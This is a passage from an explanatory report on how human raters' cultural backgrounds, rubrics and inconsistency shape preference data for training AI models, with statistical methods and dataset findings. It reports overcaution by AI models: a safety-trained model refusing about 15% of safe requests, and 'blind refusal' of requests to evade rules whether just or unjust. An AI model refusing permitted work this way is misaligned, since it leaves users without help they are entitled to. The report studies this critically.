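Even after the correction, the model trained on human safety labels refused about 15% of safe requests, which shows that a model can learn to refuse too much even when its raters have detailed rules. Both safety methods began with OpenAI's written policy, so the experiment compares two ways of teaching a model the same standard, not that standard with raters' own preferences. Because the judges were researchers who knew the policy well, the scores measure how closely the models followed OpenAI's rules, which may not be what users in different countries would want.

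### When raters fill the gaps themselves

If instructions don't cover a case, raters have to rely on what they know. Mu and colleagues describe an OpenAI experiment in which raters ranked replies to users who had written about self-harm. Some raters favoured replies that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions.

Mu and colleagues don't report how many raters chose the American phone number, where they lived or how often it happened, so the anecdote is weak evidence of a difference between countries. The raters may have been Americans who recognised the number, but people elsewhere could also have chosen it because an answer with a phone number looks more helpful than one without. The example still shows how a local assumption can enter a dataset. If enough labels favour the American number, a reward model can learn to prefer it for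 a user in Nairobi.

Recruiting raters from more countries would not necessarily solve the problem, because a Kenyan rater might favour a Kenyan hotline, which would be equally useless in Ohio. The developer can instead tell raters where the imagined user lives, or instruct them to prefer an answer that asks for the user's location or explains how to find a local service. Raters from several countries are still valuable at the pilot stage, because they are more likely to notice that an instruction assumes an American user.

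The same problem can affect requests for legal or medical advice. A rater may see "Call a lawyer" as sensible caution if lawyers are affordable where she lives, or as a polite brush-off if they are not. If her instructions are only to pick the "more helpful" answer, she has to decide which country to assume the user lives in.

### Do cultures differ on rule-following itself?

A rubric reduces differences between raters only if they interpret its rules the same way. Sparrow's rule on medicine banned medical advice and required the model to suggest asking a doctor, but allowed general discussion of biology and medicine. Suppose a user complains of a tingling leg and the model replies, "A trapped nerve is a common cause, but see a doctor if it continues." A rater who applies the rule literally might call this medical advice, while one who considers the rule's purpose might accept the answer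 because it does not encourage the user to rely on a chatbot instead of a doctor.

Research outside AI suggests that people in different countries may differ in how they judge whether a rule has been broken. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022) asked people in several countries whether various acts had broken a rule, including acts for which the rule's wording and its purpose pointed to different answers. Participants tended to follow the wording, but the strength of this tendency varied markedly between countries. Gelfand and colleagues (2011) compared how tight or loose nations' norms are, where tighter cultures have stronger norms and tolerate less deviation from them.

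Both teams studied people in general, not raters of AI answers. Their findings suggest two effects that researchers could look for in preference data. Raters from tight cultures might prefer answers that recommend following the rules, such as one telling the parent to obey the local drinking age. They might also apply the developer's rubric more strictly. Either effect could occur without the other, since someone can respect the drinking age and still read a labelling guideline loosely. Paid raters of any culture also have a reason to follow the developer's rules, because their work may depend on it.

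Researchers could test the second effect by giving raters in several countries the same rule and the same answers. Some answers should break the rule's wording but serve its purpose, and others should do the reverse. If the groups differed only on these answers, the cause would more likely be how they interpret rules than carelessness or poor English.

Models may treat rules too uniformly. Li and colleagues cite work by Pattison and colleagues (2026) on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help someone evade a rule whether the rule is just, unjust or absurd. Such a model would refuse both a user who wants to avoid a hospital's hand-washing checks and one who wants to get round a curfew imposed on a single ethnic group.

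Raters' labels are only one possible cause of blind refusal in models. A written policy against helping people break the law could also produce it, as could a dataset in which almost every request to evade a rule was harmful. Raters who think some rules deserve no obedience would probably object when a model refuses to help someone evade an unjust rule, while raters who value order more highly might accept the refusal. To measure that difference, a developer would need prompts that vary the justice of the rule and keep the rest of the request the same.

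Common ways of coding refusals can hide the distinction between a harmful act and one that merely breaks a rule. In the codebook that Li and colleagues used, a refusal counts as ethical if the stated reason is harm, illegality, or the risk of breaking a law. A refusal to hurt someone would therefore receive the same code as a refusal to defy an unjust law. Studies of how raters feel about rule-following should record the two reasons separately.

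### Public views on OpenAI's rules

OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a mix of background values and explicit rules, which the company uses in training and evaluating its models and revises in response to feedback. The Model Spec therefore resembles a public rubric for the whole model.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with the rules in its Model Spec. Participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports 80% agreement and says participants came originally from more than 50 countries and varied in age, gender, education and use of AI.

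Eighty per cent is high agreement, but like the 60:40 split discussed earlier, it could combine groups with very different views. Two-thirds of the participants might agree with the rules 95% of the time and the remaining third only 50% of the time.

The sample is also too small for reliable comparisons between individual countries. A thousand people spread evenly over 50 countries would be 20 per country. If each person gave a single verdict and 80% agreed with the rules, the margin of error for one country would be about 18 percentage points. Collecting more verdicts per person would narrow the margin only partly, because they would still come from the same 20 people. Comparing a few large regions would be more realistic.

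Longterm Wiki, a reference site that summarises the study, reports that OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase reports that the update included changes to the guidelines on political content, where a model has to choose between taking a position and staying neutral. Participants could influence the rules, but OpenAI made the final decision. The company has released the survey data, so other researchers can look for differences between groups and check which groups' objections led to changes.

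### What a strict rubric changes

A simple model shows what developers gain and lose with a strict rubric. Suppose two equally large groups of raters compare a hedged answer with a plain one. Without a rule, 70% of the first group and 40% of the second would choose the hedge. If a rule favours the hedge, raters apply it in a share c of their comparisons and follow their own taste in the rest. A group in which a share p would choose the hedge without the rule then chooses it with probability c + (1 − c)p. If the rule favours the plain answer instead, the probability is (1 − c)p. The table uses c = 0.8 and gives the reward gap, calculated from the combined labels with the Bradley-Terry formula.

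| Instruction | First group chooses hedge | Second group chooses hedge | Combined | Reward gap for hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the answer you prefer | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.20 |
| Favour the hedged answer | 94% | 88% | 91% | 2.31 |
| Favour the plain answer | 14% | 8% | 11% | −2.09 |

Either rule shrinks the difference between the groups from 30 percentage points to 6. Two raters drawn at random would agree about half the time without a rule and at least 80% of the time with one. But the two rules would teach the model opposite habits, and whoever chose between them would have influenced the result far more than the raters did. High agreement shows that raters understood and applied the rule, but not that the rule was good or that people in either group would have chosen it.

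Rule-writers make cultural choices even in small details. OpenAI's guidelines for rule-based rewards call for a brief apology in a refusal, which some users may find polite and others insincere. DeepMind consulted an in-house legal expert on its rules about medical, legal and financial advice, but the resulting advice to ask a doctor only helps users who can see one. Bai and colleagues replaced human labels for harmlessness with the judgements of a language model, which compared answers using 16 written principles. One principle was to pick the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. A dataset made this way doesn't include anyone's country of birth, but the model's judgements of politeness still depend on the text it was trained on.

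Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and say that a larger group of people should revise the principles and adapt them to the places where a model will operate. Glaese and colleagues call for more participation by users and affected groups, and warn that their method could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already agreed on a policy, and leave how to design one outside the scope of their paper.

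An important advantage of rubrics over preference labels is that people can read them. Bai and colleagues argue that no one can feasibly summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels, whereas anyone can examine a short list of principles and object to one of them. This helps only if the developer publishes the list and is willing to change it. Even then, the rules will miss things. When raters tried to provoke harm of any kind from DeepMind's Sparrow model, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered. The rules also didn't require Sparrow to admit when it didn't know something. On a test of social stereotypes, the trained model seems to have become less likely to say "I don't know" where that was the correct answer.

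A developer can ask raters to apply a rule to some features of an answer and to give their own preference on others. A rule is the best way to make raters check whether a hotline serves the user's country, which is a matter of fact. Whether a refusal should include an apology is closer to a matter of taste, so a strict rule would hide any difference between countries. If the developer keeps the two kinds of label separate, as DeepMind did, it can later change a rule's weight without collecting preferences again.

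## Testing whether groups of raters differ

Suppose raters in India chose refusals more often than raters in Brazil. The difference might reflect how people in the two countries feel about refusals, or it might come from the prompts each group saw, the length of the answers or the habits of a few raters who supplied many of the labels. To find out, an analyst can fit one statistical model that assumes every group reacts to refusals in the same way and another that lets the reaction vary by group, then check whether the second explains the labels much better.

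### Marking the pairs and fitting two models

Before anyone looks at the raters' choices, a coder marks which answers in each pair, if any, are refusals. The coder uses one definition throughout, because coding schemes differ on replies like "I can't say". A second coder should mark a sample of the same pairs, and neither coder should know how the raters voted. The marks for each pair are converted to a number z, which is 1 if only answer A is a refusal, −1 if only answer B is, and 0 if both or neither are. Hedges need a separate mark.

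The model is

Pr(choose A) = σ(α + (β + δ_g)z + γx).

The function σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the expression in brackets takes the place of the reward gap. The symbols inside it mean the following:

- α is any habit of picking whichever answer appears as A, such as the one on the left.
- β is the effect of refusing that all groups share.
- δ_g is how far group g departs from that shared effect.
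- x is another difference between the answers, usually A's length minus B's, and γ is its effect.

Without x, a preference for long answers could show up in the estimates as a dislike of refusals, since refusals tend to be short. The analyst also has to constrain the δ_g, usually to sum to zero, because adding the same amount to every δ_g and subtracting it from β leaves the predictions unchanged.

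If the two answers are equally long and raters have no habit of picking answer A, a β + δ_g of 0 for Indian raters would mean they choose the refusal 50% of the time, and a value of −0.41 for Brazilian raters would mean they choose it 40% of the time.

The model with a common effect sets every δ_g to zero, and the other estimates them from the labels. The second always fits at least as well because it has more parameters, so the analyst needs a standard for how much better is enough. One standard is the likelihood-ratio test, which doubles the difference between the log probabilities that the two fitted models give to the actual labels. If two groups did not differ, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

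The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) is a stricter standard that penalises each extra parameter by the logarithm of the number of observations. With 2,228 labels, the penalty is 7.7, so the doubled difference in log-likelihood has to exceed 7.7 instead of 3.84. BIC therefore misses more real differences. In a study large enough for the likelihood-ratio test to detect a real difference 80% of the time, BIC would favour the group model only about half the time.

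It is safer to also let γ vary by group in both models. If Brazilians care more about length than Indians do, a single γ would push part of that difference into δ_g, and the analyst would mistake a disagreement about length for one about refusals.

### Why raters and items need random effects

The formula above treats every label as independent, but 20 labels from one person mostly reflect the same taste. A random effect gives each rater a personal departure from the group's average, drawn from a bell curve whose width is estimated from the data. For refusals, the multiplier of z becomes β + δ_g + b_i, where b_i is how much more or less rater i favours refusals than the group's average. Giving each rater their own α would not be enough, because α only captures a preference for answer A, whatever A contains.

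The model also needs a random effect for each pair of answers. If 50 raters reject one rude refusal, their labels tell us little about refusals in general. If only the Brazilian raters saw that refusal, a model without this effect could overstate how much Brazilian raters dislike refusals, because it wouldn't separate their taste from the rudeness of that one answer.

A model that doesn't account for differences between individual raters can make weak findings look firm. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They rated requests and did not compare answers. To test which traits predicted the ratings, the team fitted a model with random effects for prompts, but the paper describes none for raters. Ten of the 13 traits were statistically significant predictors. More educated, male and liberal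 raters gave lower harm ratings, while people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones.

The dataset has 15,000 ratings from only 100 people, and each person's level of education is the same across all their ratings. If two ratings by the same person had a correlation of just 0.1 after allowing for the prompts, the true margins of error for traits like education would be about four times as wide as those from a model without rater effects. The findings may still be right, but they need to be checked in a second sample of people.

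### How many labels the test needs

Suppose one group chooses refusals 40% of the time and another 50%, and the analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The standard formula for independent labels is

labels per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.5 − 0.4)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is about 384 labels per group. Detecting a difference half as large, 45% against 50%, would take about 1,560 labels per group.

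Labels from the same person are not independent, so the study needs more labels. If each rater supplies m relevant labels and two labels from the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the analyst multiplies the required number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. With 20 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the study needs about 1,114 labels from 56 raters in each group.

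Those 1,114 labels must all come from pairs in which one answer is a refusal and the other is not. If 16% of pairs are of this kind, the developer has to collect about 7,000 labels per group, or 125 from each rater. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of labels per rater, with the same correlation and percentage.

| Relevant labels per rater | Raters per group | Relevant labels per group | All labels to collect per group |
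|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 384 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 108 | 538 | 3,360 |
| 20 | 56 | 1,114 | 6,960 |
| 100 | 42 | 4,186 | 26,160 |

Recruiting more people is a much more efficient way to compare groups than asking the same people for more labels. With a correlation of 0.1, a comparison with fewer than 39 raters per group cannot reach the target, however many pairs each rater judges. Outside its British and American samples, PRISM had at most 900 participants across 36 countries, an average of at most 25 per country. Under these assumptions, a comparison between two typical countries in that dataset would probably miss a difference of 10 percentage points.

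A developer needs fewer labels if it deliberately adds refusals to the comparisons, as OpenAI did when it inserted a refusal into every set of answers to a safe request. If every pair contrasts a refusal with an answer, 56 raters need to judge only 20 pairs each. However, raters then see many more refusals than they would in ordinary use, and may come to judge them differently.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. A developer should estimate it from a pilot study, because a correlation of 0.3 would raise the number of raters needed in the 20-label design from 56 to 129.

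### What can look like a group difference

The test can show a difference even when the groups feel the same way about refusals. In datasets where raters write their own prompts, the most common cause is that the groups ask about different things. If Indian raters ask more often about medicines and Brazilian raters about recipes, Indian raters will see more refusals that seem reasonable. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) faced this problem with American raters who judged whether online comments were toxic. Different groups had mostly labelled different comments, so the team compared models only within each group. Random effects for pairs help only if the groups share some of the pairs, and the best remedy is to give every group the same ones.

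Using the same response pairs across languages requires translation, which can itself change how raters label them. A polite English refusal may become curt in Portuguese, and "probably" may turn into a word that conveys more or less doubt. A developer can test for this by randomly assigning bilingual raters to the English or the Portuguese version. If those who see the Portuguese version reject refusals more often, at least part of the gap between nationalities comes from the wording or the language.

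Another problem is that people use rating scales differently. Some avoid the ends of a scale, some mostly use the ends, and some tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. Survey researchers call these habits response styles. Suppose a typical rater in one country scores an answer 90 and a refusal 70, while a typical rater in another scores them 65 and 35. The average score for refusals differs by 35 points, yet both raters prefer the answer. Turning each person's scores into a preference label compares the rater only with herself, which fully removes the difference unless the developer discards near-ties. In that case, raters who use a narrow part of the scale will lose more of their labels.

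Groups may also read the question differently. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third. It cites survey research repeatedly finding that questions work differently across demographic and cultural groups. A rater who wants comfort and one who wants facts might choose different answers under the same instruction, even if both would pick the same one when asked which is more informative. Checking that raters are consistent won't reveal this, because each can apply her own reading consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the criteria. If their interpretations differ, the developer should rewrite the question before concluding that the groups want different models.

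Careless raters push a group's results towards 50%. Suppose both groups would choose refusals 30% of the time if everyone paid attention. If 40% of the labels in one group are random clicks, that group will choose refusals 38% of the time, and the analyst may report that the group tolerates refusals more. When carelessness is equally common in both groups, it hides real differences. If a fifth of the labels in each group are random, a true contrast of 40% against 50% shrinks to 42% against 50%, and the number of independent labels needed to detect it rises from 384 to about 605.

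The raters in one country may also share a vendor, a workload and a supervisor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing conditions could change which answers raters reward, and that people working under the same conditions could shift together. They propose ways to test this but report no results. But the statistical concern applies to any shared influence. If labels from one office have a correlation of only 0.01 with one another, they give no more information than 100 independent labels, however many are collected. And if all the Indian raters work in one office and all the Brazilian raters in another, the model cannot separate the effect of country from the effect of office. Using two vendors in each country would help.

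Finally, an analyst who makes enough comparisons will find a difference by chance. Five countries form ten pairs. If the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% threshold would be 40%. The analyst should first test all the δ's together, and compare pairs only if that test is significant. Dividing the threshold by ten is another safeguard, but it increases the required sample by about 70%.

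### Raters who contradict themselves

All of these methods assume that raters have a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often have none. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They sort unstable labels into four categories: non-attitudes, where the rater has no preference; constructed preferences, which the rater forms while answering; measurement artefacts, such as a misread answer; and genuine preferences that have not yet settled.

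To see how common unstable ratings are, the team looked in PRISM and PluriHarms for cases where one person had rated very similar items. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What raters scored | How good an answer is | How harmful a prompt is |
| Similar pairs examined | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 19.9% | 35.7% |
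| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM median is hard to reconcile with the 19.9% above it. An appendix to the paper reports a much larger count of 43,933 similar pairs, 55% of them inconsistent, which fits the median better. Raters had six conversations each, with up to four answers to each opening message, so the dataset would contain about 50,000 pairs of different answers to the same message, close to the appendix's count. If that count includes these pairs, many of the supposed inconsistencies are raters sensibly giving different scores to different answers.

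The PluriHarms figure is also too high as a measure of error, because four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in meaning. For example, one prompt asked about students' grades and its partner asked about their personal details more generally. The other three pairs made the same request in different words. On these, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

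In PRISM, the team found 44 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, though this relied on their own judgement of what a person could plausibly have a view about.

Two of the constructed preferences concern hedges and refusals. A chatbot asked whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model replied that it had no strong opinion and that judging someone's character takes careful thought. One rater scored this reply twice, at 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that it can seem balanced or evasive, depending on which quality the rater has in mind at the time. Another rater scored a reply that steered away from discussing slavery at 90 and 59. If one person can see the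 same hedge both ways, a small gap between two countries' scores could come from whatever had recently drawn each group's attention.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters. They grouped the prompts in PluriHarms by theme and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random set of prompts rated by the same person. People below the median on this ratio, whom the team considered more consistent, gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Across all raters, the ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with the average harm rating, so removing the inconsistent raters would make the pool stricter.

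To measure the effect on majority votes, the team repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. However, the paper's appendix lists 17 reversals among the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% figure may combine the two, since they total 28 reversals, or 18.7%. Removing the inconsistent raters appears to have reversed the verdict on 11.3% of prompts.

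Either number is large, but it is higher on PluriHarms than it would be on ordinary data. Li and colleagues designed the dataset to draw 84% of its prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can reverse a majority. They also included both mild and severe prompts. A careful rater who scores the mild ones low and the severe ones high will vary a great deal within a theme, so the ratio may count careful distinctions as inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

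The two analyses found that age, gender, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted which raters were inconsistent. If that holds across countries, inconsistent labels are more likely to hide group differences than to create them. But the PluriHarms analysis covered only 97 people, and neither analysis focused on differences between countries. A developer should check consistency separately in each group, and report results with and without any filter for consistency.

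Checking raters' consistency takes little extra labelling. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They advise 15 to 20 repeats to judge one person reliably, which at 5% means at least 300 labels from that person. Few raters in a broad study label that many. Comparing groups requires fewer labels from each rater because the repeats can be pooled. If 56 raters each label 125 pairs and 5% of those are repeats, the group supplies about 350 repeated judgements.

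### Evidence that groups differ little

For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 choices from 550 raters. Each rater read short dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to an anxious team, and picked the better of two actions. Ten raters judged each of 2,262 dilemmas. The team counted how often each group chose the action that expressed a given trait, such as empathy or assertiveness.

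The groups were similar. Raters from England, the United States and elsewhere all chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. The largest gap between nationalities was in emotion regulation, at 50% for England and 46% for the United States. Men and women differed by no more than two points on any trait. People aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% of those aged 45 to 54.

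Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the choices as consistent across groups but report no formal test. The age gap in empathy would be about 3.2 standard errors if all the labels were independent, but about 2.1 if labels from the same rater had a correlation of 0.1. With so many group differences to compare, one of that size could easily be due to chance.

The study provides little evidence about cultural differences, because people from outside England and the United States supplied only about 7% of the ratings. Groups with the same average can also disagree about particular dilemmas. For example, Americans and the English could both average 42% even if Americans favoured empathy at work and the English favoured it at home. The study compared actions and did not measure reactions to hedges or refusals. The researchers told the models they tested to commit to one course of action instead of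 hedging.

Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) tested how well demographics predict an individual's labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the United States. Their basic model had a separate component for each rater, trained on an average of about 17 of that person's labels. They then added a component for each demographic group, and in a third version they assigned people to groups at random. The real groups predicted labels no better than the random ones, whether the team grouped people by age, gender, education or sexual orientation.

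In this comparison, demographics added nothing once the model had learned from each person's own labels. The groups' averages could still differ, because a model trained on a man's own labels already has any information his gender could have added.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limitation. The researchers combined five datasets, in which 2,614 people had judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of texts, and trained a language model to predict each person's judgement. For people whose other labels were in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions somewhat. Adding a unique number for each person improved them far more, and adding both was no better than adding the number alone. For people with no labels in the training data, adding the demographic details barely improved on predictions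 from the text alone.

The demographic details seem to have helped with familiar raters mainly by identifying them as individuals. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as her name would. Country was not among the four attributes, so the result does not show that nationality is equally uninformative.

The PluriHarms results support the same conclusion. Rater traits explained about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or about 7% once Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27%. By design, much of the variation in that dataset comes from the prompts, which limits how much any rater trait could explain.

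### Why weak prediction can hide a group difference

The ecological fallacy is inferring how an individual behaves from the average of a group. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) illustrate it with earlier research on African-American English. White raters may be more likely on average to label it toxic, but a developer can't infer from this how any particular White rater will label it.

In the earlier example of 40% against 50%, raters in the two groups would overlap considerably. With a within-rater correlation of 0.1, raters' personal rates of choosing refusals would typically fall about 16 points above or below their group's average. A random rater from the 40% group would then have a higher rate than a random rater from the 50% group about one time in three. Group membership would explain only 1% of the variation in individual choices.

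Weak prediction of individual choices, as in both studies by Orlikowski and colleagues, can't settle whether it matters which country a developer recruits from. A difference that explains 1% of the variation in individual choices is still a difference of 10 percentage points, and a reward model learns from the overall proportions. It would score the refusal and the answer equally if trained only on the evenly split group, but would score the answer 0.41 higher if trained only on the other group. Optimisation can turn that gap into a much stronger tendency to answer. To find out whether the country matters, the developer has to estimate δ_g directly and report its margin of error. If the margin is 15 points on each side, a finding of "no significant difference" leaves the question open.

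## What existing datasets reward

Public preference datasets contain hundreds of thousands of choices, some between an answer that hedges or refuses and one that doesn't. A developer can study these before paying for new labels. They show fairly clearly what the raters in each dataset preferred, but it is much harder to tell from them whether preferences differ between countries.

### Early counts of hedges

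Zhou and colleagues looked for hedges in four datasets used to train a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, including Anthropic's 2022 data and two collections from OpenAI. Hedges such as "maybe it's" appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Raters therefore chose a text with a hedge about 47% of the time.

Strengtheners such as "I'm 100% certain" were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners, which express doubt, 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They chose plain text 9% more often than texts with strengtheners.

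The reward model had a much stronger bias than the labels, which lean only slightly. Zhou and colleagues used it to score the openings of possible replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain openings and weakeners would mean that raters choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The test itself may explain part of the exaggeration, because a fragment like "I think it's" is an odd thing to score as an answer.

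The counts also don't adjust for length. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so the lean may not come entirely from human raters. A search for known expressions of doubt would also miss answers that contain "it depends on your situation" or quietly change the subject.

### Finding the features that separate two answers

The method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* does not need a list of phrases. Movva and colleagues first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then subtract answer B's embedding from answer A's. The result describes how the two answers differ, but in numbers that a person can't interpret.

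To make it readable, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild each difference from a few reusable parts:

e_A − e_B ≈ z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + … + z_32d_32.

Here e_A and e_B are the embeddings, each d is a direction that the network learns from the whole dataset, and each z is the amount of that direction in this pair. The network may use only about four of the 32 directions per pair and must set the other z's to zero. This pushes it towards recurring differences, such as one answer using bullet points while the other doesn't. A z is positive when answer A has more of the feature and negative when B does.

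To name each feature, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs with especially large values of z and prompt it to describe what distinguishes the answers. They repeat this with different pairs to get five candidate descriptions. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then chooses which answer in each of 300 other pairs better fits each description. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these choices and the actual z values. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

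About 20 of the 32 features remain in a typical dataset. Average fidelity is only 0.33, so a feature's name only roughly describes what it contains. Movva and colleagues treat the names as a starting point and recommend reading the underlying answers.

Only the last step uses the raters' choices. For each feature, a logistic regression like the one in the previous section, without the group terms, predicts whether raters choose A. It takes into account which answer has the feature and the difference in word count, x. The win-rate effect is

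average of σ(α + β + γx) − σ(α + γx),

where the first term is the predicted chance that A wins when A has the feature, and the second is the chance when B has it. The researchers shuffled which answer came first, so an effect of −14 points means that an answer with the feature wins roughly 43% of the time against a rival of equal length without it. It does not mean that the answer wins 36% of the time, which is an easy mistake to make.

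Several checks suggest that the features capture real preferences. Across the datasets, they achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% for LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena) but only 30% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset, whose raters evidently responded to a lot that the features miss.

Movva and colleagues also compared the features with 5,000 explanations written by Community Alignment's raters. An AI judge found that 60% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the four features most active in that pair, compared with 33% for four features chosen at random. One rater preferred an answer saying that intermediate language skills are enough for most jobs but that senior roles may need more, and complained that another answer was "too strict". The judge matched this explanation to a feature for advice that depends on circumstances.

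### Effects on hedges and refusals

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets after removing non-English prompts and questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. The results therefore mostly concern advice, opinions and creative requests. They are little evidence of how raters react to "I'm not sure" as an answer to a factual question, such as what the capital of Mauritania is.

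The table gives the main effects on hedges and refusals in six of the datasets. The Reddit data compare comments by upvotes, and PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset with 28 raters. The last column shows how often the two answers in a pair differed on the feature.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Win-rate effect (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
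| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| PRISM | Informs in several sentences instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
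| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |

In both HH-RLHF and PRISM, raters disliked responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF could learn to avoid all expressions of uncertainty, when raters may only have wanted it to answer where it could. Their feature combines uncertainty with deflection, so it's unclear from the labels whether raters disliked the uncertainty or the deflection. HH-RLHF was also one of the four datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

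Advice that depends on the user's circumstances fared better, with an effect of +1 in Community Alignment, equivalent to winning 50.5% of the time instead of 49.5%. That would make almost no difference to a developer even if it were certain, so on average raters neither rewarded nor punished this kind of hedge. Passing the paper's significance test doesn't show that an effect is large, since 29 of the 31 named features passed in this dataset, including at least four of the six with effects of three points or less.

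Raters' preferences about neutrality are harder to interpret. PRISM's raters disliked answers that gave definitive opinions, but they disliked refusals to give an opinion even more. They also favoured neutral discussion of religion and a neutral, non-partisan tone, by 9 points each. Movva and colleagues conclude that these raters wanted the model to engage and to present several viewpoints.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half is doubtful. The feature closest to it, not presenting both sides' arguments, had an effect of zero. Two other PRISM features have almost the same name but opposite effects. An answer with a "neutral, impersonal tone" that avoids first-person opinions gained 5 points, while one that "avoids personal opinions" in a "neutral, informational tone" lost 8. Either these features differ in a way their names don't show, or raters' reactions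 to neutrality depend heavily on the subject.

LMArena's voters penalized refusals more than any other feature the method found there, while the raters in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF penalized answers that did not refuse. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had refused a sexual or otherwise disturbing request and the other had complied. Voters almost always chose the one that complied. In one pair, the user had asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers. Movva and colleagues consider such votes unsafe, and later reversed some of them to see how a reward model would change.

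The −31 must apply to partial or softer forms of declining as well as outright refusals. An AI judge found an explicit refusal in at least one answer in 8.8% of the LMArena pairs, about half the share in which the refusal feature is active.

### Why the gaps between datasets don't show cultural differences

The table's contrast between permissive voters on LMArena and cautious raters at Anthropic may not reflect a difference between cultures. Most of Anthropic's raters were in the United States, and many of LMArena's anonymous voters may be too. The contrast could be between two groups of Americans, or even between the same person's choices in two settings. Someone in Ohio might vote against a refusal on LMArena because it blocked the story she asked for, then favour one the next day in a paid task that asks which answer is less harmful.

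The datasets differ in at least four ways: the raters, the prompts they write, the instructions they receive and the answers they compare. Anthropic asked its workers to provoke harmful answers, while LMArena's visitors ask for whatever they like. Anthropic's instructions may also have favoured evasive answers. A refusal from an early Anthropic chatbot might be a single curt sentence, whereas one from a newer model on LMArena might include an explanation and an alternative.

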